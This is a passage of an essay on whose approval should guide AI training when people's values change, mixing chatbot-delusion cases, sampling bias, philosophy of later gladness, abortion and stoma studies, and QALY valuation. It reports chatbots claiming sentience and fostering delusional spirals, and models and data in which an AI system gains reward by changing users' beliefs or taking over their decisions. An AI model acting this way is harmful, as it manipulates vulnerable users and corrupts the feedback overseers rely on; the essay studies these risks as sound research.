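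The Human Line Project is a support group for people who, after long conversations with a chatbot, came to believe, for example, that it was conscious or that they had made a world-changing discovery with it. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports that Etienne Brisson, a young Canadian entrepreneur, founded the group in March 2025 while his uncle was in a psychiatric hospital. The uncle had come to believe that his AI companion was capable of love. The group had around 200 members in January 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026). The Hustle later put the number at about 400, with some 20 attending meetings each week.

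These are obvious people for an AI developer to consult, but they reached the group by an unusual route. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation by the *Observer* newspaper, describes Jim, an English sign-maker who spent hours a day talking to the chatbot Grok and ended up in a psychiatric unit. Months later he bought a phone whose built-in news feed happened to show him an article about Brisson. With a different phone, he might never have found the group. People would have no reason to look for it if they recovered without suspecting the chatbot, and they wouldn't want to if they still believed that the chatbot loved them. The group also vets newcomers, because defenders of AI disrupted early meetings.

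By April 2026 the Human Line had collected 376 self-reported cases. Six months earlier, OpenAI had estimated that 560,000 ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, though it called the estimate uncertain. The two figures count different things, but there is about one collected case for every 1,500 people in the estimate. Nobody knows how the people who haven't reported their experiences would describe them.

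The group helped supply the conversations for the first detailed study of such cases. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a Stanford-led project, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users. They found other participants through a survey, word of mouth and journalists. An AI model labelled each message using 28 categories, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. On average, conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message in which either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest.

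The logs were recorded as the events happened, so faulty memory can't distort them. They are strong evidence that chatbots have behaved in these ways, but they can't show how often this behavior occurs or why some users become deluded and others don't. Moore and colleagues left out logs that were in other languages, hard to read or without signs of delusion. If chatbots also claim to be sentient in thousands of conversations that end harmlessly, those conversations are not in the data. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026, so people harmed by newer chatbots in other ways are largely missing too.

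Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were only those "willing and able" to report harm. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The study includes that person's log, as it accepted material from relatives as well as users, but that person could not have served on a panel of raters.

Lawsuits also affect who comes forward, because a person who is suing has more reason to share their logs than a person who just wants to forget. The Human Line works with lawyers who are suing AI companies, and its first employee, Allan Brooks, is suing OpenAI over his own spiral. OpenAI, the defendant in his case, helped fund the Stanford study. These interests are not a reason to dismiss the logs.

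### Deferring to whoever is in the room

A developer might invite a few members of such a group to a meeting and accept whatever they say. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò argues against making this a habit. His example is a phone call with Helen, a journalist who offered to give him a story because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". Táíwò is Black, but he didn't grow up in the kind of poor, segregated neighbourhood she had in mind. His parents entered the United States under a law that favoured skilled workers, and the advantages that followed helped him become a professor. If he had grown up in such a neighbourhood, he writes, he and Helen probably wouldn't have been on the phone together.

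Táíwò argues that people who reach an influential room often get there because they differ from the people they are supposed to represent, so anyone who defers to them takes on that distortion. He accepts that deference may still be an improvement, since the person in the room may know more than anyone else there, but he objects to treating the room's membership as fixed. He also doubts that suffering reliably teaches people anything, and calls pain "a poor teacher".

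He prefers the example of Flint, Michigan, where residents reported discoloured, foul-smelling tap water soon after the city changed its supply in 2014. State officials insisted that the water was safe, and later produced a report that left out two contaminated samples. Residents worked with laboratory scientists, gave testing kits to their neighbours and proved the report wrong. Testing kits can bring in evidence from households that would never send anyone to a meeting. A developer could similarly send short questions to every patient on a clinic's list instead of inviting three of them to its offices.

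Táíwò criticises a popular use of standpoint epistemology, the theory that people's social position shapes what they know and that marginalised people have some advantages as a result. Tilton and Toole, who defend the theory, largely agree with him. In *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, they argue that belonging to a group doesn't automatically give anyone a standpoint. People achieve one by working together to understand their situation, and the differences between their experiences help. They think the theory calls for including marginalised people, and that outsiders who habitually defer never learn to ask critical questions themselves. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, adds that outsiders can achieve such a standpoint too, and that denying this gives them an excuse for ignorance.

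This answers the charge that standpoint theory requires deference, but it doesn't solve the sampling problem and may make it worse. People who have worked through their experience together are a smaller and more similar group than people who have merely had it. Members of the Human Line who talk every week may well understand their spirals better than someone who recovers alone. But they may also have come to tell the story in the same way, and then twenty raters from the group would give a developer far fewer than twenty independent judgements.

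### Reaching the people who are missing

The most thorough remedy is to enrol people before they change. A hospital could sign up everyone on the waiting list for stoma surgery, record what they expect and contact them at set times afterwards. Researchers would then know who had stopped responding and what they were like beforehand. Even so, many may drop out, as happened in the study of permanent and reversible stomas.

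Enrolment works badly for changes that nobody expects. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, so a study of 100,000 users might find about 70 in that week. Moore and colleagues call for studies that follow users over time and are carefully designed to avoid harm. But a researcher who sees a participant becoming deluded has to step in, and then can't observe what would have happened otherwise.

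Following up with people who leave or don't reply can take less work than it sounds. In the invented survey, 620 people didn't reply, of whom 300 endorsed the change and 320 regretted it. If a researcher picked 62 of them at random and persuaded them all to answer, about 30 would be endorsers. Multiplying that by ten and adding the 300 endorsers who replied the first time gives about 600 out of 1,000, which is the correct figure. Persuading all 62 would be difficult, because they have already ignored one request and may have good reasons to want to be left alone.

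AI companies could find people whom no support group reaches, because the companies have records of users' conversations. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers. But the companies would then choose whose cases to include, and automatic searches make mistakes. In the Stanford study, an AI model flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, and human reviewers confirmed only 82 of them.

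Relatives can sometimes answer for those who can't, though this still leaves out people without close relatives. They may know how much a person slept or spent, but they can only guess whether he would have endorsed the change, and they can miss its cause. Jim's family encouraged him to use his laptop during his crisis because nothing else kept him still. They had no idea the chatbot on it might be making him ill.

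Weighting means counting some answers more heavily to make up for people who are under-represented. Suppose that half of the 1,000 people had planned surgery and 80% of them endorse it, while the other half had emergency surgery and 40% of them endorse it. If half of the planned patients and a fifth of the emergency patients reply, regardless of their opinion, 69% of the replies will be favourable. Giving the two groups equal weight brings the estimate to the true figure of 60%. But if people reply according to their opinion, as in the original example, weighting only reduces the estimate from 79% to 77%. Weighting corrects only for differences that the researcher can see, and the researcher can't see regret among people who don't reply.

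If a developer can do nothing else, it can still publish the lowest and highest levels of support consistent with the replies. This range is often too wide to support a conclusion, but a stated assumption can narrow it. If at least a third of the 620 people who did not reply endorse the change, but they are no more favourable than those who did reply, the true share of people who endorse it lies between 51% and 79%. Readers who find this assumption too generous can use a different one.

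People who have not changed are a selected sample too. Current members of a religious group are those it suited and any who are afraid to leave. New Acropolis had 710 core members in France in 1991 and 260 in 1997, so a survey of members in 1997 would have missed everyone who had left. Kent and Swanson describe a team that studied another group, the Church Universal and Triumphant, and had not planned to interview anyone who had left. The team's leader met about 30 former members only at the end of the study, and the published results did not include their allegations.

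Raters who have never had a stoma are also a mixed group. Nearly all of them never needed one, but a few considered surgery and refused it. The raters are unlikely to include people who refused and then became seriously ill, and cannot include those who died. A developer who worries that a panel of people with stomas leaves out those who fared worst should also worry about the same gap among the people who advise against surgery.

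## Whether approval after a change shows that the change was good

Endorsement, meaning a person's approval of having changed, may not show that the change was good. Suppose a developer reached everyone who had ever had stoma surgery, and nine in ten said they were glad of it. These people live with the result, and Premise 5 gives authority to the values they now hold, so it treats their endorsement as the best possible evidence that the surgery was right. But the surgery helped to produce those values, and if they had decided differently, they might have been just as pleased with that decision.

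### Being glad of a life there was no reason to choose

People often decide what to do by imagining how they will look back on it. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires*, Harman (2009) starts with a harmless case in which she is deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film. She realises that tomorrow she will be glad if she worked, and concludes that she should work. By "glad" she means preferring what happened to the alternative, whatever the person's mood.

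A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby could reason the same way. If she conceives now, she will love the child and will not wish she had waited. Harman accepts this and thinks the girl's later preference would be entirely reasonable. The girl should still wait, because having a child at fourteen would make it much harder to get an education and to be a good mother.

If the girl waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad of that child too, so the same reasoning supports both conceiving now and waiting. Harman argues that conceiving now is still unreasonable, because waiting would be so much better that an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see it.

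Asking which choice would leave a person more glad doesn't help either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and barely makes ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. But if Mary had the child, she would find it unbearable to imagine the child not existing, whereas if she didn't, she would feel only mildly satisfied that she had been sensible. Love produces stronger preferences than prudence does, so comparing the strength of her approval would favour the worse choice.

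Harman traces the mistake to the plausible-sounding principle that if a person reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and will be no worse placed to judge then, she should have that preference now. A similar principle may well be true of beliefs, because beliefs are always meant to be true, and a better-informed future self is a kind of expert on what is true. But reasonable preferences depend partly on whom a person loves, and the girl does not yet love a child who doesn't exist.

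Later approval can still be good evidence. In Harman's example, she should work on a paper because that is the better option, and she will later be glad she did for the same reason. Approval is not good evidence when it has some other source. Harman lists several such sources, including misleading evidence, love for a particular person, and being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

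The last of these matters most for value change. Harman describes deaf adults who are glad that nobody cured their deafness when they were babies, because deafness has shaped their characters, friendships and interests. They don't identify with the very different hearing people they might have become. She considers their preference reasonable, but denies that it shows what parents should choose for a baby whose character deafness has not yet shaped.

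Harman also believes that it is worse to be deaf than to hear. Howard (2015) rejects that belief in *Transforming Others*, but agrees that the argument from later gladness fails, since parents who chose a cochlear implant would also be glad of their choice. Howard gives the example of an old circus clown who, as the story goes, blessed his father on French television for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. Even if the clown's approval is completely sincere, it doesn't justify what his father did. Howard thinks future attitudes can help justify a decision made for someone else only if we consider all the relevant futures, including the one in which the boy grows up with healthy legs and does something else.

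Stoma surgery can resemble either the paper or the baby. If a woman is glad of her stoma because she is no longer in pain, her reason was available before the operation and applies to other patients. If she is glad because she met her husband in a support group, or because the illness made her who she is, her reason is excellent, but the next patient can't learn anything about surgery from it. Parents may mix the two kinds of reason. In her later paper on testimony, Harman discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses about parenthood because they will think of how glad they are that their children exist.

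### Women on both sides of a time limit

Researchers can rarely observe both futures, but the Turnaway Study came close. It compared women who obtained abortions with women whom clinics turned away because they had passed the time limit (Live Science). The team recruited women between 2008 and 2010 at 30 facilities, each with the latest limit of any within 150 miles (Rocca, Kimport and colleagues, 2015, *Decision rightness and emotional responses to abortion in the United States*). Two women who wanted an abortion equally could therefore get different outcomes because one was a few weeks further into her pregnancy.

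*Women rarely regret decision to get abortion* (Rapaport, 2020) describes a study of 667 women who had abortions, some in the first trimester and some just under the gestational limit. Researchers interviewed them a week afterwards and then every six months for five years. At each interview, 95% said the decision had been right for them. Steinberg notes in a commentary, *Decision rightness and relief predominate over the years following an abortion*, that the researchers' statistical model put the probability of a woman saying so at 99% by the fifth year.

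Their feelings were more mixed than their judgments of the decision. Newser reported that a week after the abortion, 51% felt mostly positive, 17% felt negative and 20% had few or no feelings. After five years, only 6% felt mostly negative. The study's lead author pointed out that a woman can feel regret and still think she did the right thing, which is Harman's distinction between a mood and a preference. UCSF's *Five Years After Abortion, Nearly All Women Say It Was the Right Decision* (2020) notes that many US states require waiting periods and counselling on the assumption that women may come to regret an abortion. The results are strong evidence against that assumption.

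They don't show that having an abortion was better than having the child, because most of the women who were turned away also came to accept what happened. Diana Greene Foster, who led the project, reports in *The Turnaway Study* (2020) that 65% still wished a week later that they could have had the abortion, but only about 4% did after five years. The two groups answered different questions, and a woman can stop wishing she had had an abortion without thinking it was right to refuse her one. Still, a campaigner on either side could quote one of these figures as proof that women are glad of the outcome the campaigner favours, and both would be making the mistake Harman describes.

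Critics have focused on who took part. Only 38% of the women the researchers approached agreed to join, which an anti-abortion activist objected to in 2018. The researchers defended the rate by pointing to the stigma of abortion. If 95% of the women who joined thought their decision was right, the share among all the women approached could in principle be anywhere from 36% to 98%. The lower figure is far-fetched, because it would require every woman who refused to have regretted her abortion. The researchers recruited women while they were seeking abortions, so later regret can't have influenced who joined. But doubts at the time could have, and women who came to regret their decision may have been more likely to drop out.

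Making a choice can also reconcile people to its outcome. Psychologists have repeatedly found that after choosing between two options, people value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. *Constructive Alignment*, which reviews this research, says the effect is most common when people's original preferences were weak or uncertain. A patient who hesitated for months over whether to have surgery might therefore come to approve of whatever she decided.

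Harman leaves open a more demanding rule, which none of her cases contradicts. Under this rule, a person should do something if she would reasonably be glad she did it and would reasonably regret not doing it. A developer could apply the rule to stomas by also surveying people who were offered surgery and refused. If 90% of those who had the operation were glad and 85% of those who refused were glad too, the 90% figure would be very weak evidence about which choice was better. It would be much stronger evidence if most of those who refused wished they had accepted, provided the two groups had been about equally ill. But patients usually choose the option they expect to suit them, so both groups could also be right about their own cases. The Turnaway Study largely avoided that problem because a time limit, rather than the women's own choice, determined who received an abortion.

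### Contentment with the only option on offer

Sometimes people approve of their situation because they have no other. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers call a preference "adaptive" when it has shrunk to fit what is available. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to women in severe poverty who had come to regard hunger or a husband's violence as normal. She argued that governments should not treat these women's satisfaction as proof that they have what they need, and should instead ask what they are able to do and be.

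An outsider who applies this idea can easily overrule people whose lives she doesn't understand. Serene Khader tried to limit that danger in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). On her account, a preference is adaptive in the worrying sense if it conflicts with a basic level of flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change if the person reconsidered it in better conditions. The outsider can check the last part of this definition with the person herself.

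In the study of new stoma patients described earlier, satisfaction rose among those who had no prospect of a reversal but not among those who had one, so people with permanent stomas might seem to resemble the fox. One way to test for sour grapes is to ask whether a patient would accept a risk-free operation that gave her a healthy bowel. Many would surely say yes and could still be glad of their surgery, because they would be comparing the stoma with good health in the first case and with Crohn's disease in the second. Only the second comparison bears on the choice that the woman with Crohn's disease has to make.

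Elizabeth Barnes has warned that calling preferences adaptive makes it easy to dismiss what disabled people say about their own lives. A critic who already assumes that deafness is a misfortune can dismiss every deaf person who disagrees as having merely adapted to it, so no testimony could count against the assumption. Hearing people have also adapted to the only life they have known, yet nobody discounts their preference for hearing for that reason. A developer that discounted disabled raters because they had adapted would be adopting the values of people who had adapted to life without a disability.

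Harman mentions Barnes's criticism and avoids it, because her argument doesn't require the deaf person to be mistaken about anything. Similarly, a developer can believe a deaf rater who says she prefers her life as it is, and train a chatbot to describe such lives accurately, without inferring that other people should choose deafness or avoid it.

### When an AI system can bring about the approval

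Unlike researchers who survey stoma patients, a chatbot can help cause the change on which people later judge it. The usual mathematical model of an AI system leaves out this influence because it scores the system's actions by one fixed standard. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) adds the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own way of scoring actions, and an action can move the person from one state to another. If no course of action is best by the standards of every state the person could reach, the scores alone don't determine what the system should do.

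Suppose an AI system can either cause a change in someone or leave things alone. She scores the change 2 beforehand, but will score it 9 if it happens. Leaving things alone scores 6 by either standard. The system's choice then depends on whether it maximises her scores from before the change or after it.

| Whose scores count | Cause the change | Leave things alone | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
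| The present self | 2 | 6 | Leave alone |
| Whoever exists at the end | 9 | 6 | Cause the change |
| Both selves equally | 5.5 | 6 | Leave alone |
| Whoever exists at each moment, over three periods | 2 + 9 + 9 = 20 | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | Cause the change |

A system trained on the changed self's score earns three extra points by causing a change that the person did not want. It doesn't have to deceive the raters, because after the change she sincerely approves. The fourth rule seems fairer because each self scores only her own time, but it also rewards the change once three periods are counted. With only two periods, the total is 11 if the system changes her and 12 if it doesn't, so it leaves her alone.

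If w is the share of the weight that goes to the changed self, causing the change wins when

2(1 − w) + 9w > 6, which means w > 4/7, or about 57%

Giving special weight to people who have lived through value change means raising w. A developer that made them its main source of feedback would move w close to 1, where the system has the most to gain from creating more people like them.

In the paper's example, an AI system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob at first hates the idea and scores it −100, but once he believes the theories, he scores each further exposure at 100. A system that adds up his scores as they come in will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. The paper compares standard training on human feedback to the second row of the table, because raters judge an answer only after reading it, when it may have flattered or persuaded them.

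Always letting the present self decide can also harm people. Suppose a man believes that his neighbours are spying on him. He scores treatment at 2, but after recovering he would score it at 9. The scores are the same as before, yet here most people would side with the later self. The paper makes the same point about Bob, whose story one can rewrite so that the influence seems welcome without changing the mathematics. So a developer can't tell from the scores alone which self to trust.

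Serving the present self can make someone miserable. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. If an AI system pushes him into that life, he will come to hate it, but a system that serves his original ambition will keep him there anyway.

The paper also tests a cautious rule that permits influence only if every self the person could become would score the result at least as highly as doing nothing. In the example, the rule blocks the change because of the present self's score of 2. This protects Bob but also leaves the deluded man untreated. Each of the eight rules the paper compares either allows influence that seems wrong or forbids too much.

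*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a later paper from Google DeepMind, models what happens to a whole society when AI assistants keep favouring people's earlier values. Each simulated person has an assistant with a running estimate of their values. At every step, the estimate moves part of the way towards the person's current values, and the assistant's influence moves the person part of the way back towards the old estimate.

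Suppose a person's position on some value moves from 0 to 10. At each step, the assistant moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward her position, and the assistant's pull moves her a fifth of the way back toward the old estimate. After one step, the estimate is 1 and she has slipped to 8. The assistant has undone some of the change simply by treating her as the person she used to be. In the simulations, assistants that adapt too little can lock people into values that no longer suit their circumstances. The model assumes that circumstances determine which values would serve people best, and the researchers say they draw no ethical conclusion from that. But the simulations do show how a developer trying to avoid manipulating anyone could still hold people back.

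### What users approved of in conversations with Claude

People's ratings of real chatbots offer some evidence on whether they approve of being influenced. *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), the analysis of Claude conversations that Tahseen cited, uses two separate datasets. The first is 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. An AI model checked them for three kinds of risk: that the chatbot would distort the user's beliefs, that the user would hand over moral judgements to it, and that the user would let it make or script personal decisions. Severe risk to beliefs, the most common severe kind, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

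The ratings come from the second set, 563,612 interactions between October 2024 and November 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Of these ratings, 79.8% were positive. As Tahseen noted, for each of the three kinds, the approval rate was higher than this where the risk was moderate or severe.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Positive ratings fell well below the baseline when users appeared to have acted or made a moral judgement against their own values. In the first set of data, for example, some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me". But ratings stayed above the baseline when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Most such users in the first set went on believing it and expressed no regret.

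The users who had come to believe something false are much like the changed self in the invented example who awards a 9, because the standard they would need to object has changed too. The users who felt regret still had their old values and could see that they had gone against them. But their low ratings are partly a matter of definition, since the researchers often identified these cases by users' expressed regret. The ratings therefore don't show that users can generally tell when a chatbot has led them away from their values.

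The study has other limits, most of which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Users choose whether to leave a rating, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they could not detect regret that came a month later and that the user never mentioned to Claude. The data cover only Claude, and the first two authors worked for its maker, Anthropic. Most importantly for premise 5, a false belief or a regretted text message isn't a lasting change in what someone cares about. The results show that approval can accompany harmful influence within a conversation, but it is only a reasonable guess that the same happens with slower changes in values.

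A reward model doesn't necessarily reproduce its users' preferences. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 invented conversations in which users invited the chatbot to take over. They generated 32 answers to each and selected the reward model's top-scoring answer from larger and larger batches. The share of selected answers that took over from the user did not change substantially as the batches grew. Anthropic's training had evidently avoided most of the bias that raw ratings would have introduced, but it had not made the reward model penalise answers that took over.

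### Four tests for a legitimate change

If approval alone can't show whether a change was good, a developer needs another way to decide which changed values to respect. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that people should endorse a change on reflection, that the change should rest on accurate information, and that the AI system's part in it should be subject to limits on manipulation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* cites Nora Ammann on legitimate influence, and she emphasizes whether people can direct the change in their own values. The rule that every possible self must agree suggests another test, approval by both the earlier and the later self.

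Reflection removes approval that comes only from a passing mood. It would probably lead some of the users who sent Claude's messages to withdraw their approval, since they regretted the messages almost at once. It would not change the approval of the clown, who has had a lifetime to think about his legs, or of the teenage mother, who will still love her child however long she reflects.

A person's approval passes the test of information if they would still approve after learning the facts. Bob might not, if he learned that the conspiracies were invented. The clown and the mother pass again, because neither is mistaken about anything. The test is also hard to apply before a change because, if Paul is right, some of the relevant knowledge isn't available yet.

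Looking for manipulation means examining how the change happened, whatever the person now thinks of it. This finally excludes the clown, whose father changed him by force when he was a child. It also counts against a chatbot that wears down a hesitant patient with flattery. But illness and accidents change people's values without any manipulation, and people sometimes recover from delusions after treatment they didn't agree to. The teenager may conceive without pressure from anyone and still be making a mistake, so the absence of manipulation doesn't show that a change was good.

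The strictest test requires both the earlier and the later self to approve of the change, and the example with scores of 2 and 9 fails it. The test is more workable if the earlier self has to approve only of how the decision is made. The woman with Crohn's disease might dread a stoma but still agree that her surgeon should give her one if she wants it after talking to three people who have stomas and waiting a month. Someone who has recovered from a psychotic episode can write down how he wants others to treat him if he has another. The deluded man who has never been ill before can't easily do this, so a rule requiring both selves to agree needs exceptions for people who can't currently judge their own situation.

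All four tests require a developer to know why someone's preferences changed, and records of people's choices may not reveal that. *Moral Change or Noise?* reports an experiment in which people chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. In each session they judged 60 pairs, including six that came up repeatedly. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over up to two weeks, gave a different answer to the same pair 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. Their answers changed more often when the choice was hard.

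Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers. They may also have been tired and taken shortcuts, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. The paper concludes that researchers can't tell from these choices alone which explanation is right, even over several sessions, and calls for methods that also collect people's reasons.

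These were hypothetical decisions over a few days, and a change that unfolds over years would leave more evidence of its cause. But most preference data contain much less of this evidence than the experiment did. If a woman with a stoma votes for answer B, you can't tell from her vote whether she chose it because the operation ended her pain or because she can no longer imagine being anyone else. A developer would have to ask her and keep her answer with the vote.

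## The difference between knowing about a change and having a right to decide

Suppose a developer has asked the rater with a stoma why she chose answer B and stored her reasons with her vote. The developer could count that vote more heavily on two grounds. She may know more than other raters about what the answers describe, or she may be owed a say because the answers affect her, regardless of how much she knows. The five premises don't separate these grounds. The first four concern knowledge, but the fifth uses the word "authority", which could mean that her values are a reliable guide or that she is entitled to have them count.

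For the woman with Crohn's disease, the two grounds apply to different people. She has never had a stoma, so she knows less about living with one than anyone on a panel of stoma patients. But the decision is hers, not the panel's, because it is her body. Similarly, a taxpayer who has never seen a stoma bag can reasonably claim a say in how the health service spends its budget, because they help pay for the operation, while a stoma patient visiting from abroad has no such claim, though they may know all about the bags.

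Some people both know about a change and have a right to decide. People with stomas, for example, have a stake in whether a chatbot describes them as objects of pity, because the people they live among may have learned about stomas from it.

It matters whether a developer gives patients extra weight for what they know or because they are affected, since evidence about their knowledge bears only on the first reason. If a test showed that nurses described stoma patients' daily lives at least as well as the patients did, the developer would lose its reason to give patients extra weight for knowledge, but they would still have a claim to a say as affected people. The fiftieth patient interviewed will rarely mention a practical detail that the first forty-nine all missed, but if patients are owed a say, the fiftieth is owed as much of one as the first.

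### Whose values go into a quality-adjusted life year

Health services have had to choose openly between these grounds, because the choice affects which treatments they pay for. They count a treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), the value of a health state multiplied by the years spent in it. To judge a new treatment, a health service compares it with the existing one:

cost per QALY gained = extra cost / extra QALYs

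If a drug costs £12,000 more than the existing treatment and moves a patient from a health state valued at 0.6 to one valued at 0.9 for two years, it gains 0.6 QALYs at £20,000 each. Valuing either state differently would change the cost per QALY, even if the drug had the same effect on the patient.

NICE explains in *Better data for better decisions* that England uses the public's values because they reflect what society considers important. The new value set NICE adopted in August 2026 did not change this. One reason NICE gave for replacing the old set was that the UK's population had changed, so the old values might no longer meet its requirement to reflect the general population.

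Under guidance dating from 2003, Sweden, by contrast, long preferred values from "persons in the health condition in question" to averages from people who had only read a description, as Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2017) report in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*. The Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency (TLV), which decides which medicines Sweden subsidises, has since dropped this stated preference from its rules. Under its general guidelines, *Allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2026), which it has applied since 1 October 2026, companies must still start from what patients with the condition report about their own quality of life. But the patients may report this through a standard questionnaire, provided the company states which value set it used to score the answers. TLV's application template, *Mall för hälsoekonomisk analys*,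 doesn't prescribe a value set.

A company could therefore ask patients to describe their health and then score their answers with the public's values, which is roughly the English method. TLV may not have intended a change. In its consultation on the draft, *Nya allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2025), it wrote that these criteria would not alter its assessments in substance and that it had updated some passages to match current practice. The English rule still stands in 2026. The Swedish rule still requires asking patients about their lives, but it no longer gives preference to their valuations.

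### The arguments in 82 articles

In *Whom should we ask?*, Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020) reviewed the published arguments about whether patients or the public value health states more accurately. They searched three databases for work published up to October 2017, found 3,651 articles, and kept 82 with arguments for one side or the other. Two of the researchers sorted the arguments into 16 for patients' values and 19 for the public's.

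The most common argument for relying on patients' judgments is that they know what the condition is like, whereas members of the public depend on a short description. Healthy people may also overlook differences between conditions. Paralysis down one side of the body may seem about equally bad to them with or without the loss of speech, but a patient who can still speak knows how much worse losing it would be. Other arguments are that the public may be prejudiced against disabled people, and that a policy affects patients most.

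Some arguments for relying on the public's judgments rather than patients' are that patients' judgments may be inaccurate. Patients may have forgotten what full health makes possible, or be unable to admit how ill they are. Two articles compare them to a contented slave, whose happiness doesn't show that slavery is harmless to him. The remaining arguments would apply even if patients' judgments were accurate. Taxpayers fund the health service, so they should decide how it spends their money. Everyone in a public system is in effect insured before knowing which illness they will get, so the values people hold at that stage should count. Patients also have a vested interest, because they stand to gain if the service pays for their treatment.

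Helgesson and colleagues conclude that both sources have serious faults, but that patients are probably the more accurate one because they are better informed. They call this suggestion inconclusive and say it would be overturned by evidence that patients don't know more about their condition than people who have read a description of it. They disclose that one of them had earlier helped to produce the Swedish values based on people's own health.

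Their conclusion is more convincing for some tasks than for others. A patient surely knows more about her present condition, but a time trade-off asks her to compare it with full health. Brazier and colleagues point out that someone who has been ill for many years may find full health as hard to imagine as a healthy person finds illness. The strength of the conclusion also depends on what a state of health is. Nobody can correct the patient if it consists only of how life feels, but if it includes what a person is able to do, outsiders may notice lost opportunities that she has stopped missing. Helgesson and colleagues accept this, and think it is the main weakness of relying on patients.

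They dismiss the taxpayer argument as irrelevant to accuracy, and they are right, because paying for health care doesn't make anyone better at judging how bad an illness is. The argument could still be a good one about who should decide, which they regard as a separate question. Even then, it doesn't justify the surveys that health services use. Respondents imagine being ill and say how many years of their own lives they would give up to be healthy. Nobody asks them how they want the health service to spend their taxes, so an average of their answers is no more a decision by society than an average of patients' answers would be.

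The taxpayer argument also does not apply well to AI. A chatbot subscriber can expect good service, but she has not bought a right to decide how the chatbot advises other people. The people with most at stake in an answer about stoma surgery are those who will receive the answer, and most of them don't have a stoma yet. People considering the operation therefore have a stronger claim to a say than people who have had it, even though the second group knows more about it.

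Helgesson and colleagues treat vested interest as a question of accuracy, since patients might distort their answers to get treatment. They think this is unlikely in practice, because patients often value their condition more highly than the public does, which weakens the case for improving it. This reasoning doesn't apply to treatments that prolong life, because a higher value strengthens the case for those.

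The objection makes more sense as a claim about the right to decide. The rule that nobody should judge their own case applies even to honest people, and a patient whose valuation was exactly right would still gain or lose from the result. But taxpayers also have an interest in lower taxes, so if a health service applied the rule evenly, it would disqualify almost everyone. In 1996, an American expert panel tried to avoid this problem by appealing to the "veil of ignorance", the idea that people should choose without knowing their own position. But real survey respondents know whether they are ill, and most are not.

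### How patients' values can count against a cure

Suppose the public values a condition at 0.6 and patients value it at 0.8. A cure raises the value to 1, so it gains 0.4 QALYs a year by the public's values and 0.2 by the patients'. A treatment that gives someone another year of life with the condition gains 0.6 by the public's values and 0.8 by the patients'. The table adds invented prices for each treatment.

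| | Public's value (0.6) | Patients' value (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs from a year of cure | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Cost per QALY if the cure costs £10,000 a year | £25,000 | £50,000 |
| QALYs from an extra year with the condition | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Cost per QALY if the extra year costs £21,000 | £35,000 | £26,250 |

If the health service pays up to £30,000 per QALY, it will fund only the cure when it uses the public's values, and only the life-extending treatment when it uses the patients'. No other value would make both treatments look better, because the two gains always add up to 1:

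(1 − v) + v = 1

Here v is the value of the condition. A treatment that saves a patient's life and restores her to full health gains one QALY a year whichever group the service asks.

Writers on each side have used the half of this result that suits them to argue that their preferred source of valuations is kinder to patients. Helgesson and colleagues reject both arguments, because being useful to someone doesn't make a valuation more accurate. But there is a real complaint about fairness, because patients who work hard to adapt to an illness rate life with it more highly, which makes curing them look less worthwhile than curing people who made no such effort.

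The problem gets worse if a government judges conditions by mood alone. People with kidney failure or paraplegia often report moods close to those of healthy people, so a policy based on mood might spend very little on preventing either condition. In *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, Loewenstein and Ubel (2008) object that patients don't think these conditions are harmless. They asked people with colostomies to imagine having 120 months to live, and how many of those months they would give up to spend the rest with normal bowel function. The median answer was 18 months, which values life with a colostomy at 102/120, or 0.85, of life with normal bowel function. These people could be nearly as cheerful as anyone else and still strongly want to be rid of the colostomy. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that neither happiness nor choice can be the only standard,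 and that governments will have to combine them differently in different cases.

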